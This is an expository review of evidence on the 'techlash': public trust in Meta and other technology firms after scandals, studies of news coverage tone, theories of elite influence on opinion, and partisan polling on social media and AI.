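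The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was suing to break up Meta, used this study as evidence of monopoly. It argued that furious users stayed because they had nowhere else to go. The U.S. District Court (2025) rejected the argument. It found that the sentiment surveys mainly measured the company's reputation in the news. Sentiment had risen, for example, when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his fortune, which had no bearing on how well the apps worked. The court also found that users did have alternatives, above all TikTok and YouTube.

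Both sides accepted that people had stayed, but they disagreed about why. Evidence from the trial also showed how much a new feature could change behaviour. When Meta gave most Instagram users its short videos, called Reels, and withheld them from a control group, people with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app. By contrast, Meta could find no consistent effect on behaviour from the worst scandal in its history.

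Older Americans had shown the same gap between opinion and behaviour for years. The share of Facebook users aged 50 and over who were very concerned about privacy rose from 29% in 2011 to 52% in 2018, the largest rise of any age group. Over the same period, AARP notes, the share of people aged 50 to 64 with a Facebook page grew by 18 points, to 52%, and the share among those aged 65 and over grew from 18% to 32%. Some of the increase in concern may have come from new users who were warier than existing ones.

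### What these comparisons cannot show

The ideal study would compare people who heard about the scandal with similar people who did not. News of Cambridge Analytica reached nearly everyone at once, so researchers have no such comparison group and must build a substitute from earlier behaviour or from other services. Turjeman and Feinberg, in *When the Data Are Out*, a study of a data breach, warn that this is harder when a service is changing or when its users influence one another. Researchers then have to separate the response to the event from changes that were already under way. Facebook had both problems. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would show more posts from friends and fewer from publishers, and its users' behaviour depends on what their friends do there.

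Other news also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the stolen data on opinion. When Gallup interviewed people from 2 to 8 April, they were also hearing about Russian advertisements and Zuckerberg's coming testimony. Weeks later, the European Union's new data protection law took effect, and companies emailed people many privacy notices.

Two polls from 2018 don't show whether the damage to Facebook grew or faded, because they asked different questions. In March, 41% trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, and in a Harris Poll that October, only 22% trusted it with their personal information. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also scored between 17 and 21 points lower in the October poll, so the most likely explanation for Facebook's 19-point drop is that the Harris question was harder to answer yes to.

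The Harris Poll also asked people how their view of each company had changed over the past six months, and 48% said they now saw Facebook more negatively. These answers depend on memory, and people tend to reconstruct old opinions from current ones. Taken literally, the 48% leaves out the first month of reaction to Cambridge Analytica, because six months before mid-October was mid-April, a month after the scandal began. Respondents were probably reporting a general sense that Facebook had become worse. The comparison between companies is more reliable, since the same memory problems apply to each. Only 10% felt more negative about Amazon and 7% about Microsoft.

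### The Facebook documents and harm to teenagers

The reaction to Haugen's documents was strong, but it is hard to separate from the effects of other events. One of Meta's internal scores compares how much people think Facebook cares about its users with how much they think other companies care about theirs. In October 2021 it fell to zero, which a company document described as "about as low as a company can go". Haugen gave a television interview on 3 October and testified to the Senate on 5 October. On 4 October, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all went down for about six hours. The FTC's account attributes the zero to both the outage and revelations about the company's failings, and their effects on the score can't be separated.

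Gallup's yearly rating of the internet industry barely moved. It had reached its low a few weeks before The Wall Street Journal began publishing Facebook's internal documents, so they cannot have caused the turn in favourability. Facebook's reputation had little room to fall, since in 2020 it already ranked behind every other technology company in Meta's own survey.

Most of the evidence on teenagers has come out through litigation. After dozens of states sued in October 2023, courts unsealed more internal material, which Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group critical of the companies, has summarised. In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users and classed 58% as having some level of social media addiction, mild in 55% of users and severe in 3.1%. The states allege that an internal audit in 2022 found that an Instagram feature had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate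 adults to teenagers in a single day.

The yearly rating again stayed about the same, at least until 2024. Confidence in large technology companies did fall in the year that included the two jury verdicts against Meta, but bad news about AI may explain the drop.

The effect in court was far larger. In August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general and to restrict how teenagers use its apps, according to Tech Policy Press. The states had alleged that Meta knew it was exposing children to serious mental harm and misled the public about it, News From The States reports. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

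### What the lasting triggers had in common

Cambridge Analytica was still costing Meta money in 2026. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, reports that the August settlement includes $459 million for state claims over the 2018 scandal. This is in addition to a $5 billion federal penalty in 2019 and a $725 million settlement with users. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, who have their own disputes with Meta, but the sums are a matter of record.

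Four features come up repeatedly in explanations of why some scandals last: victims whom people can picture, documents from inside the company, harm to children, and proof that the company knew. The table compares the five triggers on these features, along with one other scandal, the hack that Facebook disclosed in September 2018. The hack exposed details such as the email addresses and phone numbers of up to 30 million users.

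| Trigger | Victims people can picture | Inside documents | Children | Evidence the company knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | No | Yes, from the government | No | Disputed | No lasting fall in ratings of the companies |
| Russian interference, 2017 | Voters in general | Few | No | Unclear | Concern split by party |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, from 2015 | Record fall in trust; penalties until 2026 |
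| Facebook hack, 2018 | No | No | No | No | Industry rating 45% before, 43% a year later |
| Facebook documents, 2021 | Teenage girls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company's score at zero; industry rating flat |
| Harm to teenagers, 2023 on | Yes, by name in court | Yes | Yes | Alleged; Meta denies it | Industry rating flat to 2024; verdicts and settlement |

The hack appeared to be a serious breach, but the internet industry's rating hardly moved over the following year. It came six months after Cambridge Analytica and affected about a third as many people. Outsiders stole the data from Facebook, and no document contradicted the company's account of what had happened. John Gerzema, chief executive of the Harris Poll, told Vanian that consumers forgive a company more readily when a problem looks like an aberration rather than a failure of its leadership. The hack fits that description, but Cambridge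 Analytica does not, because Facebook had known about it for more than two years and kept quiet.

Proof that a company knew about a problem isn't enough on its own to turn public opinion, however. After Cambridge Analytica, Zuckerberg promised Congress an investigation of other apps that had held large amounts of user data. The internal report came out through litigation about five years later, and Kint says it showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including Russia, China and Iran had had access. Two senators wrote a letter about it, but it got little other attention. Internal documents showed that the company knew, but nobody could point to a person whom the access had hurt or an election it might have swung. Controversies over Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and over Amazon's and Microsoft's government contracts, also had little effect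 on ordinary opinion in 2018. In the Harris Poll, 39% of people said their view of Amazon had improved over six months, while 10% said it had worsened.

Public trust can also turn without a scandal involving children, as it did after Cambridge Analytica. Children seem to matter mainly for legal action and cooperation between the parties. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about Russian interference but worried about privacy to similar degrees, and attorneys general from both parties jointly brought the case over harm to teenagers.

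This evidence comes from half a dozen cases, picked partly because they became famous, and almost any list of features would appear to fit so few. Causation also runs both ways. Lawyers prefer cases with sympathetic victims and written evidence, and their lawsuits then force companies to release more documents, as happened with both Cambridge Analytica and the teenage harm claims. Some of the proof that a company knew therefore emerged because the scandal survived in the courts, and does not explain why it survived.

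## Studies of how the news covered technology companies

Most people learned about Cambridge Analytica and the Facebook documents from the news, so a change in how journalists covered technology companies may explain part of the change in opinion. Researchers who have measured the coverage agree that it became more critical, but their dates for the shift range from the mid-1990s to 2017, mostly because they measured different things.

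### Less enthusiasm from the 1990s

The longest record comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017), an industry-friendly think tank in Washington. Its researchers judged the tone of 250 articles that The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post published between 1986 and 2013. In the 1980s and early 1990s the articles were largely favourable and focused on the economic and military advantages of new technology. From the mid-1990s they more often raised possible harms, such as lost jobs, environmental damage and less face-to-face contact.

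ITIF's *Is Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech?* (2017) reports that the number of clearly positive articles fell from 15 in 1986, or 60% of that year's sample, to 4 in 2013, or 16%. These percentages imply samples of only 25 articles a year, so the 1986 figure has a margin of error of about 19 points. The 44-point fall is still too large to be due to chance, but samples this small can't show in which year the tone changed. The fall also doesn't mean that hostile articles increased by the same amount, because many articles may have become balanced.

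ITIF attributed the change partly to the sources journalists quoted. About 46% of quotations from civil-society organisations were critical in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with 77% afterwards. It also blamed financial pressure, since newsrooms lost 39% of their writers between 1994 and 2014 and had less time to check what critics told them. ITIF argued that the gloom was unwarranted because technology had not become more dangerous. Its sample can't support that argument, because the researchers studied news articles, not the harm technology caused.

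Journalists at ITIF's launch event disagreed that reporters had a new incentive to be negative. "'Technology works' is not a news story," said Ashley Gold of Politico, who added that new products still received fawning coverage. Bennett (2017), in *Journalists too mean to tech companies*, objected that journalism serves readers, not the industry. ITIF replied in *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* (2017) that it had not called reporters too mean and that they should check their sources' claims more carefully. It acknowledged leaving out online media because it wanted publications that had existed for all thirty years studied. This probably made coverage appear to sour more sharply, since many technology blogs that appeared in the 2000s were enthusiastic about new products.

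Pew Research Center's *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) suggests that, midway through this period, journalists were already ambivalent about what technology did to people but still admired the companies that made it. Researchers coded 437 technology stories from 13 months of mainstream American news. Positive themes about technology's effects narrowly outweighed negative ones, by 30% to 27%. The most common positive theme was that technology makes people more productive, and the most common negative one was that the internet is unsafe. Coverage of companies was much more favorable. Of the stories about Apple, 42% described it as innovative and superior, while 17% suggested that its products didn't live up to the hype. ITIF scored articles about technology in general, which helps explain why the turn in its data comes so early.

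### 2017, when scandals replaced product launches

In *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), Nirit Weiss-Blatt studied technology companies using 253,462 news articles and blog posts from American sites, 130 company statements, and interviews with 13 technology journalists and 5 public relations professionals. She used monitoring software to find the peaks in each company's coverage over a year, then looked at which stories had caused them.

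In ITIF's podcast transcript *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash*, Weiss-Blatt explains that in a typical year before the techlash, coverage of technology companies peaked around product launches, stock market flotations and takeovers. Privacy, layoffs and investigations got far less coverage. In 2017 coverage peaked around scandals instead, and reporters moved from reviewing gadgets to investigating business practices. In October 2016 she had proposed a study of how promotional and uncritical the technology press was, but she changed the subject when the 2017 data contradicted her hypothesis. Her finding deserves some extra weight because it went against what she expected.

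Her interviewees traced the techlash to Trump's election, but her content analysis points to many events at once, including several that had little to do with him. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber employee, published her account of sexual harassment at the company. Yahoo admitted that a 2013 breach had affected 3 billion accounts, not 1 billion. Apple acknowledged slowing down older iPhones, and false stories spread on social media after a mass shooting in Las Vegas.

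Both accounts can be right if the election changed what reporters were looking for and the companies then gave them plenty to report. One interviewee told Weiss-Blatt that the election was the underlying theme even though journalists wrote more about other things. Attitudes also seem to have changed before most of the scandals. In December 2016 Kara Swisher, the editor of the technology site Recode, said that journalists would have to be tougher on everybody in 2017, according to USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR*. But Weiss-Blatt's interviewees were recalling their own conduct some years later, and a single dramatic cause is easier to remember than a gradual change. Her method is also more likely to pick up sudden changes, because a story shows up as a peak only if it dominates a company's coverage that year.

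### Scoring tone by computer

Other researchers have used software to score the tone of thousands of articles about Facebook. The investor Erik Torenberg reproduces a chart of such scores in *The Techlash That Never Happened*. The chart shows the average monthly sentiment of New York Times articles that mention Facebook declining from about 2013. Torenberg doesn't explain how the articles were scored.

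The researcher Joe Hovde also analyzed coverage in the Times but got a different date. BuzzFeed News' *Here's What The Facebook Media Backlash Really Looks LIke* reports his analysis of more than 87,000 articles about Facebook from the Times, USA Today, the Guardian and BuzzFeed between 2006 and 2018. Hovde scored each emotive word from −5 to +5, with "fake" counting as −3 and "growth" as +2. Positive sentiment in the Times declined steadily from 2006 to 2016, and negative sentiment rose steeply in late 2016, around the time of the election.

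The two results are compatible. An average tone score falls when positive words become rarer, even if negative words don't become more common, so the decline Torenberg found from 2013 may be the same slow loss of enthusiasm that Hovde found. Hovde measured positive and negative words separately, which made the jump in 2016 visible.

Word scores are a crude measure, though. The most common negative words in Hovde's Times articles included "killed", "death" and "protests", which suggests that many of the articles mentioned Facebook in passing while reporting bad news about something else. One of the most common positive words in USA Today was "like", which is also the name of a Facebook button. The most common word pairs are better evidence that the subject of the coverage changed. In earlier years they included "Barack Obama", "World Cup" and "tea party", and from 2016 "fake news" was prominent.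 Unlike the other papers, the Guardian was covering advertising and privacy in its Facebook articles as early as 2007.

UNSW Online's *Media Sentiment Analysis on Major Tech Companies* covers more than 250,000 articles from 30 outlets and finds that the average tone towards every company it tracked fell between 2015 and 2019, with an especially sharp fall for Facebook in 2017. Amazon had the most positive articles of any company. Helles and Lomborg's *Techlash or tech change?* (2024) analyses Danish coverage of Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg. It concludes that coverage had been changing for years before Cambridge Analytica, and that "backlash" is therefore a misleading word for a gradual process.

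| Study | Sample | Measure | When coverage turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 250 articles on technology, three US newspapers, 1986–2013 | Researchers' judgement of each article | Gradually, from the mid-1990s |
| Torenberg | New York Times articles mentioning Facebook | Average monthly sentiment | From about 2013 |
| BuzzFeed News | 87,000 articles on Facebook, four outlets, 2006–18 | Positive and negative words, kept separate | Slow loss of positive tone, then a negative jump in late 2016 |
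| Weiss-Blatt | 253,462 articles and posts on large technology companies | Subjects of the biggest peaks in coverage | 2017 |
| UNSW Online | Over 250,000 articles on major technology companies, 30 outlets | Automated sentiment score | Falling from 2015; Facebook sharply in 2017 |
| Helles and Lomborg | Danish coverage of Facebook and Zuckerberg | Automated content analysis | Gradually, before 2018 |

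The years each study covers also limit what it could find. ITIF's sample ends three years before the 2016 election, and a study that starts in 2015 can't detect a turn in 2013.

None of these studies corrects for the news as a whole becoming more negative. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt used language models to label the sentiment of 23 million headlines from 47 news outlets popular in the United States, and found that headlines had become more negative since 2000. Some of the slow decline in the tone of technology coverage must therefore be part of this general trend. The trend is a poor explanation for the abrupt jump that Hovde found, although political news of every kind was probably more negative after the 2016 election. Most likely, reporters gradually lost their enthusiasm over a decade or more, and prominent, hostile coverage of the companies began in the months after the election.

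### How the companies answered

Companies responded to different scandals in much the same way. Weiss-Blatt calls the pattern the "Tech PR template for crises" and describes its parts in her Techdirt article. The company presents itself as a victim, saying that it built something good with good intentions and bad actors misused it. It apologises, but surrounds the apology with reminders of past good work and a promise to do better, which reduces its responsibility. Then it lists the fixes already under way and adds that the work will never be done.

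To Weiss-Blatt, this last line sounded like an admission that the problems might be too big to fix. In the podcast, Rob Atkinson, ITIF's president, offered the kinder interpretation that any industry whose products keep changing will keep running into new problems. She agreed that bad actors adapt to each new safeguard, so companies more or less have to use the line.

Critics mocked the apologies, and one journalist suggested that Facebook appoint a chief apology officer. Weiss-Blatt collected comments on the template from journalists and campaigners, but she did not test it on ordinary users. Zuckerberg's apologetic testimony in April 2018 did not visibly restore users' trust.

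By October 2021 Facebook had stopped apologising. Weiss-Blatt's *TECHLASH 2.0*, published in Techdirt, describes the company's response to the Haugen documents as claims to be the victim, attacks on the accuser, denial, excuses and reminders of its good works. Zuckerberg told investors that the reporting was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The reporting was coordinated, whether or not the picture was false. Seventeen news organisations published at the same time, after a public relations firm helping Haugen had approached their journalists.

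Weiss-Blatt also describes a "pack mentality" in ordinary reporting, in which journalists watch what The New York Times and other prestigious papers cover and then write the same story from the same angle. Thousands of critical articles may therefore reflect the judgement of a few editors. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, says former Times employees told her the paper wanted its technology reporters to find things that companies should answer for, though other Times staff told her they had felt no such pressure. Her account is second-hand, and she gave it to an interviewer who had worked on a technology company's communications team (McKenzie, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*).

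### Was it only a quarrel between journalists and technology firms?

Torenberg argues that the techlash was "primarily a media phenomenon", while the average American went on liking technology. He suggests that the media had a financial motive, since Facebook's revenue passed newspapers' advertising revenue in 2013, around the time coverage began to turn more negative. He gives more weight to status and politics, since technology companies were taking influence and talent from older institutions, and people on the left came to see them as having helped Trump after helping Obama.

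Leonid Bershidsky, a Bloomberg columnist, reached a similar view, though he admits to being biased against these companies because they had all but ruined his profession. His column, reprinted in The Business Standard as *The so-called ‘Techlash’ is mostly in the minds of the media*, points out that Facebook faced negative news sentiment on an average of 255 days a year from 2018 to 2020, more than any other S&P 500 company. In the same period its daily users increased by hundreds of millions, and its market value doubled between the start of 2018 and the time he was writing. RealClearPolicy's *COVID-19 Killed the 'Techlash'* (2020) counts more than 600 news articles that used the word in 2019 and questions whether the phenomenon existed outside "a narrow echo chamber".

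In Nieman Lab, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a less conspiratorial explanation for the hostile coverage. He argued that once Google, Facebook and Uber were no longer start-ups, reporters stopped writing profiles introducing them to readers and covered them like oil and drug companies, which make the news mainly when they do something wrong. This fits the gradual loss of positive coverage better than Torenberg's account does, because companies grow gradually. But it doesn't explain why Amazon, which was also very large, got so many more positive articles than Facebook.

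Torenberg's claim described the public accurately for about a year. The press had turned against technology companies by 2017, but Gallup's rating of the internet industry did not fall until 2018. Torenberg's undated essay mentions Twitter's ban on Trump, so he wrote it in 2021 or later. By then, more Americans viewed the internet industry negatively than positively.

Other institutions lost favour too, a point that Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* makes about Pew's figures for technology companies. But more than half of each fall in Gallup's rating, in 2018 and in 2021, was excess change.

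Bershidsky's evidence on users and share prices also shows less than he thinks, because people often keep using a service they don't trust. He writes that people would leave in droves if they really considered the companies evil. But while use grew, he reports that global trust in technology companies fell from 76% in 2017 to 68% in 2021, according to Edelman's survey.

Torenberg has a stronger case about how much people cared. He cites a poll in which technology ranked low among the industries that people wanted presidential candidates to criticise. The Week's *The backlash to the tech backlash* accepts that opinion outside the elite had become slightly more negative, but calls the change a "nebulous hand-wave" and not a firm belief. Gallup and Knight Foundation, by contrast, called the techlash "real, widespread, and bipartisan" in March 2020. Their survey supports that description of people's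 opinions, but it didn't measure how important people thought the issue was. Many people disliked the companies, but few seem to have thought the matter urgent.

### Does coverage set public concern?

According to agenda-setting theory, the amount of news coverage an issue receives influences how important people think it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign by asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched the emphasis in the news they received. The match doesn't prove that the news came first, but Shanto Iyengar and colleagues supplied experimental evidence in the early 1980s. They showed people edited television newscasts over a week, and viewers who saw extra stories about a problem generally came to rate it as more important.

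The techlash only partly fits agenda-setting theory, which predicts that people will consider an issue more important as news coverage of it grows. Before 2016 there was little coverage to have any effect, since in 2010 Pew Research Center found that technology made up less than 1.6% of mainstream news. After that, coverage grew and became more hostile, but polls mostly show a fall in the companies' popularity rather than a rise in the issue's importance to people.

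The timing gives mixed evidence on whether the coverage turned the public against the companies. The press turned before the public did, which supports an effect. By Weiss-Blatt's account, the press also had a short "second honeymoon" with the companies early in the pandemic, and Gallup's rating of the internet industry recovered a little that summer. But people were also relying on video calls and deliveries at the time, which could have improved the rating on its own. Comparisons between companies also support an effect. Facebook had the darkest coverage and lost the most trust, while Amazon had the most positive coverage and many people said in late 2018 that their view of it had improved. But reporters and readers may both have been reacting to what the companies did.

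However, heavy coverage of the Haugen documents barely changed the industry's rating, and the people most critical of internet companies were those who thought badly of the news media.

News coverage can have effects without changing the average person's mind. Bershidsky thinks officials and politicians respond to sustained media sentiment out of long habit, even when users don't. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have also tended to rewrite their user rules after long runs of bad press.

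The best-known account of what happens to such an issue over time is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay on the environmental movement. The cycle has five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. A dramatic event then causes alarm, together with optimism that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, people gradually realise how much money a solution would take and what sacrifices many of them would have to make. Interest then declines as they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. Finally, the problem enters a long period in which it gets less attention than at its peak but more than at the start, and the laws and agencies created during the alarm remain in operation.

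The early stages are easy to recognise in the techlash. Specialists had complained about privacy for years before the public became alarmed in 2017 and 2018. The drawbacks of acting against the companies also became apparent, because their services were free and useful and most Americans still preferred that the companies, not the government, set the rules on content. The predicted decline in interest is harder to find. Coverage softened only briefly in 2020, and new documents and trials kept bringing the subject back until 2026.

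Downs thought the cycle could run more slowly for some issues, and he expected the environment to hold attention longer than most because pollution was visible, it threatened nearly everyone, and people could blame a small group of villains. Social media companies are also easy to blame. His cycle describes attention rather than approval, and attention can fade without approval recovering. Gallup's rating of the internet industry stayed low after 2021, with no sign that people warmed to the companies when the news moved on.

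### The tone of AI coverage

Early news about generative AI resembled technology coverage before 2017. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) analyses 10,902 mainstream headlines about ChatGPT and AI, from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 to March 2023. The headlines were more positive than negative. More than 65% of the most frequent words concerned large technology companies, while words about jobs, diversity, ethics, copyright and gender together accounted for 6%. The articles themselves may have given these subjects more space, but the headlines' emphasis on companies and launches is close to what Weiss-Blatt calls "product journalism".

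Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, collected 24,827 articles from around the world published between January 2018 and November 2023 and scored their tone with a language model, which, unlike word lists, takes context into account. The coverage was mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most positive, and those about regulation and security were neutral to negative. The number of articles jumped after major AI developments and policy discussions.

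Because tone differs between topics, the average tone of AI coverage will fall if regulation and security take up a growing share of it, even if journalists write about each topic exactly as they did before. Something like this may have happened to Facebook as its name came up more often in political stories. An average alone can't show whether the mix of topics changed or reporters became more hostile, so a useful study of AI coverage would also have to track the tone within each topic. These two samples end in 2023, too early to show how journalists treated the disputes over AI that followed.

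Negative coverage isn't necessarily well informed, either. Lee cites a November 2023 Reuters report about a letter in which OpenAI employees reportedly warned their board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a system that could solve grade-school math problems. The report didn't mention OpenAI's research, published that May, on solving such problems in small steps, which would have helped readers judge how alarmed to be.

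The order of events also seems to differ from the techlash, when journalists turned against technology companies before the public did. In August 2023 Pew found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while news coverage was still mostly neutral to positive. Their worries could have come from films, from their experience of social media or from the minority of alarming stories. They could also have come from positive stories. A computer will score a cheerful article about a chatbot that writes good advertising copy as positive, but the same article may worry a copywriter.

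## Evidence on politicians, insiders and other opinion leaders

Many of the critical stories about technology companies quoted senators, former employees and academics, and readers may have taken their opinions from these people rather than from the reporters. Political scientists broadly agree that leaders can change public opinion, but they disagree about how often leaders are following it instead.

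### Zaller's account of mass opinion

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard theory, the Receive-Accept-Sample model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that most people have no fixed view on most political questions and put together an answer when a pollster asks.

People first *receive* messages from politicians, experts and journalists, mostly through the news, and those who follow politics closely receive the most. They then *accept* some messages and reject others. Attentive people can tell which party a message comes from and tend to reject it if it clashes with their own loyalties, while people who pay little attention accept most of what reaches them. When a pollster asks a question, people *sample* the reasons that come to mind most easily, usually recent ones, and answer according to the balance of those reasons.

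Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of student notes on the book, gives the probability of a liberal answer as L/(L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative reasons in the person's mind. If a Republican voter has accepted three reasons to regulate Facebook and one reason not to, the probability that she favours regulation is 3/4. If Republican politicians then spend a year describing regulation as censorship, and she accepts four more reasons against it, the probability falls to 3/8, even though she still accepts all her original reasons.

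Leaders' effect on public opinion depends on whether they agree. When both parties' leaders say the same thing, voters have no partisan reason to reject the message, and opinion moves in both parties. When the leaders disagree, attentive voters accept their own side's message and reject the other's, so opinion in the two parties moves apart.

Surveys show the pattern the theory predicts when leaders are divided. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) finds that in 2008 data, Republicans and Democrats differed most on policy among the best-informed voters. These voters' opinions on unrelated issues also went together. Among well-informed people, 73% of those who opposed higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who supported higher taxes. A view on taxes doesn't imply a view on abortion, so people probably learned the combination from party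 leaders. Zaller concedes that people reasoning from their own values could produce the same pattern.

### Do leaders lead or follow?

In the same essay Zaller withdraws part of his theory. He now thinks that politicians follow "latent" opinions, which polls may not detect, more often than his book allowed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls showed no such strong commitment, but Kennedy acted as if it existed. When leaders choose their positions by guessing what voters want, their cues still have some effect, but polls in which voters agree with them make that effect look larger than it is.

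Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, found stronger evidence that voters follow politicians. In a YouGov article about his book *Follow the Leader?*, he explains that voters usually choose a candidate for reasons other than policy, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's policies. Their earlier policy views rarely changed their votes. Zaller considers this perhaps the best evidence that presidents and candidates can change what their supporters tell pollsters. But it also suggests that these opinions matter little in elections, since partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." If so, a large party gap in opinion on regulating platforms may have little effect on votes.

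Researchers can test whether leaders shape public opinion or follow it by choosing at random who hears a leader's view. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, did this with eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state. The researchers chose positions likely to have little local support, on subjects such as the minimum wage and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. They surveyed registered voters by telephone and dropped the few who already agreed with their legislator on every issue. The legislators then wrote to the rest on official letterhead, and a seemingly unrelated survey a week later asked for their views again.

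In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to a random half of 1,146 voters. Of the 395 the researchers reached again, those in the letter group were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him. The second experiment compared three kinds of letter from seven other legislators: one with no position, one with a position and almost no justification, and one with a position and a full argument. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the brief letter moved voters by 0.04, as if four in every hundred had switched from disagreeing to agreeing. The letter with the full argument moved them by 0.02, which could be due to chance. Legislators lost no detectable approval among voters who disagreed with them.

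The researchers assigned the letters at random, so the legislators cannot have been following those voters' opinions. But the effects were small and came from a single letter by a Democrat in one state. National leaders can repeat a message for years, though their voters also hear replies to it. The experiments also had legislators publicise positions their voters disliked, which politicians usually avoid.

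### Why each party turned against the platforms

Leaders of both parties criticised the technology companies, but for different reasons. Democrats talked about disinformation, foreign interference and the companies' size, and in March 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook. Republicans talked mainly about censorship of conservatives. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports how each party's voters answered Pew Research Center's questions over six years.

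| Share who say | Republicans 2018 | 2020 | 2024 | Democrats 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media companies have too much political power | – | 82% | 84% | – | 63% | 74% |
| Social media sites probably censor political views they dislike | 85% | 90% | 93% | 62% | 59% | 74% |
| Major technology companies favour liberals over conservatives | 64% | 69% | 71% | 28% | 22% | 22% |
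| Government should regulate these companies more | 44% | 48% | 45% | 57% | 46% | 60% |

Republicans believed that social media companies censored users well before the most famous example, in January 2021, when Facebook, Twitter and other platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts after his supporters stormed the Capitol. The companies thought his posts could lead to more violence. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats at odds over social media companies banning Trump* reports that 58% of Americans thought the companies were right, including 89% of Democrats but only 21% of Republicans. Even among moderate and liberal Republicans, 62% thought the companies were wrong.

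The public was less sure that the suspension should last. In a Marist poll that PBS NewsHour (2021) reported in mid-January, half of Americans wanted the platforms to let Trump back once he left office. Pew Research Center's *Americans divided on whether Trump should be permanently banned from social media* (2021) found that 49% favoured a permanent ban in April and 50% opposed one.

The suspension seems to have strengthened Republicans' existing belief that censorship was likely. The share who thought it "very likely" rose from 60% in 2020 to 68% in 2022, and was 66% in 2024. Republicans' confidence in large technology companies halved in the year to June 2021, though their ratings of nearly every industry also fell around that time.

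In its January 2021 survey, Pew also ran an experiment on platform rules. It asked a random part of the sample whether companies should remove aggressive posts by elected officials that might encourage violence, and asked the rest about similar posts by ordinary users. In both groups, 63% favoured removal. Among those asked about officials, 88% of Democrats favoured removal and 64% of Republicans opposed it. The experiment did not vary which party's leaders supported the rule, so it cannot show how much of this gap came from party cues.

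Zaller's theory explains some of these results. Leaders of both parties said the companies were too powerful, and large majorities of both parties' voters agreed. The parties disagreed far more about what the companies should do. The theory explains opinion on regulation less well, because the party gap was 13 points in 2018, almost disappeared in 2020 and was 15 points in 2024. The figures also don't show that leaders took these positions before voters did. Republican politicians had good reason to attack companies that most of their voters already thought were biased.

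Democrats grew more suspicious of the platforms as the politics of the companies' owners appeared to change. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon reinstated Trump's account. The share of Democrats who thought social media sites probably censored political views rose from 66% in 2022 to 74% in 2024. The share who thought technology companies favoured conservatives rose from 16% in 2018 to 25% in 2024. People may notice a change in owners' politics without a politician pointing it out.

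Since then, the complaint about political power has become somewhat less common. In June 2026, 69% of Americans thought social media companies had too much power in politics, down from 78% in 2024 (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). Gallup's measure of confidence in large technology companies fell over the same two years, so people can evidently worry less about the platforms' political influence while losing confidence in the industry.

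### Insiders who became critics

Some of the harshest criticism of social media came from people who had built it. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in November 2017 that the site exploited a vulnerability in human psychology. Chris Hughes, a co-founder, called in May 2019 for the government to break up the company. Neither man spoke for a party, so on Zaller's theory Republicans and Democrats had no obvious reason to reject their criticism.

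Any effect of their remarks on opinion is hard to find, though. Parker spoke about a week after the congressional hearings and four months before the Cambridge Analytica reports. All three fell between the same two yearly Gallup polls, so the polls cannot isolate his influence. Hughes spoke a few months before Gallup's 2019 poll, in which the internet industry's rating was only 2 points lower than the year before.

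Christopher Wylie and Frances Haugen had more visible effects because they brought documents as well as opinions. Reporters, legislators and lawyers could use the documents even when the public's general view of the industry barely changed. Insiders seem to have influenced the public mainly by giving evidence to others.

### Republicans and Democrats on AI

Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on AI. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives those for 2026.

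| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | higher than Democrats | 59% | 50% | 49% |

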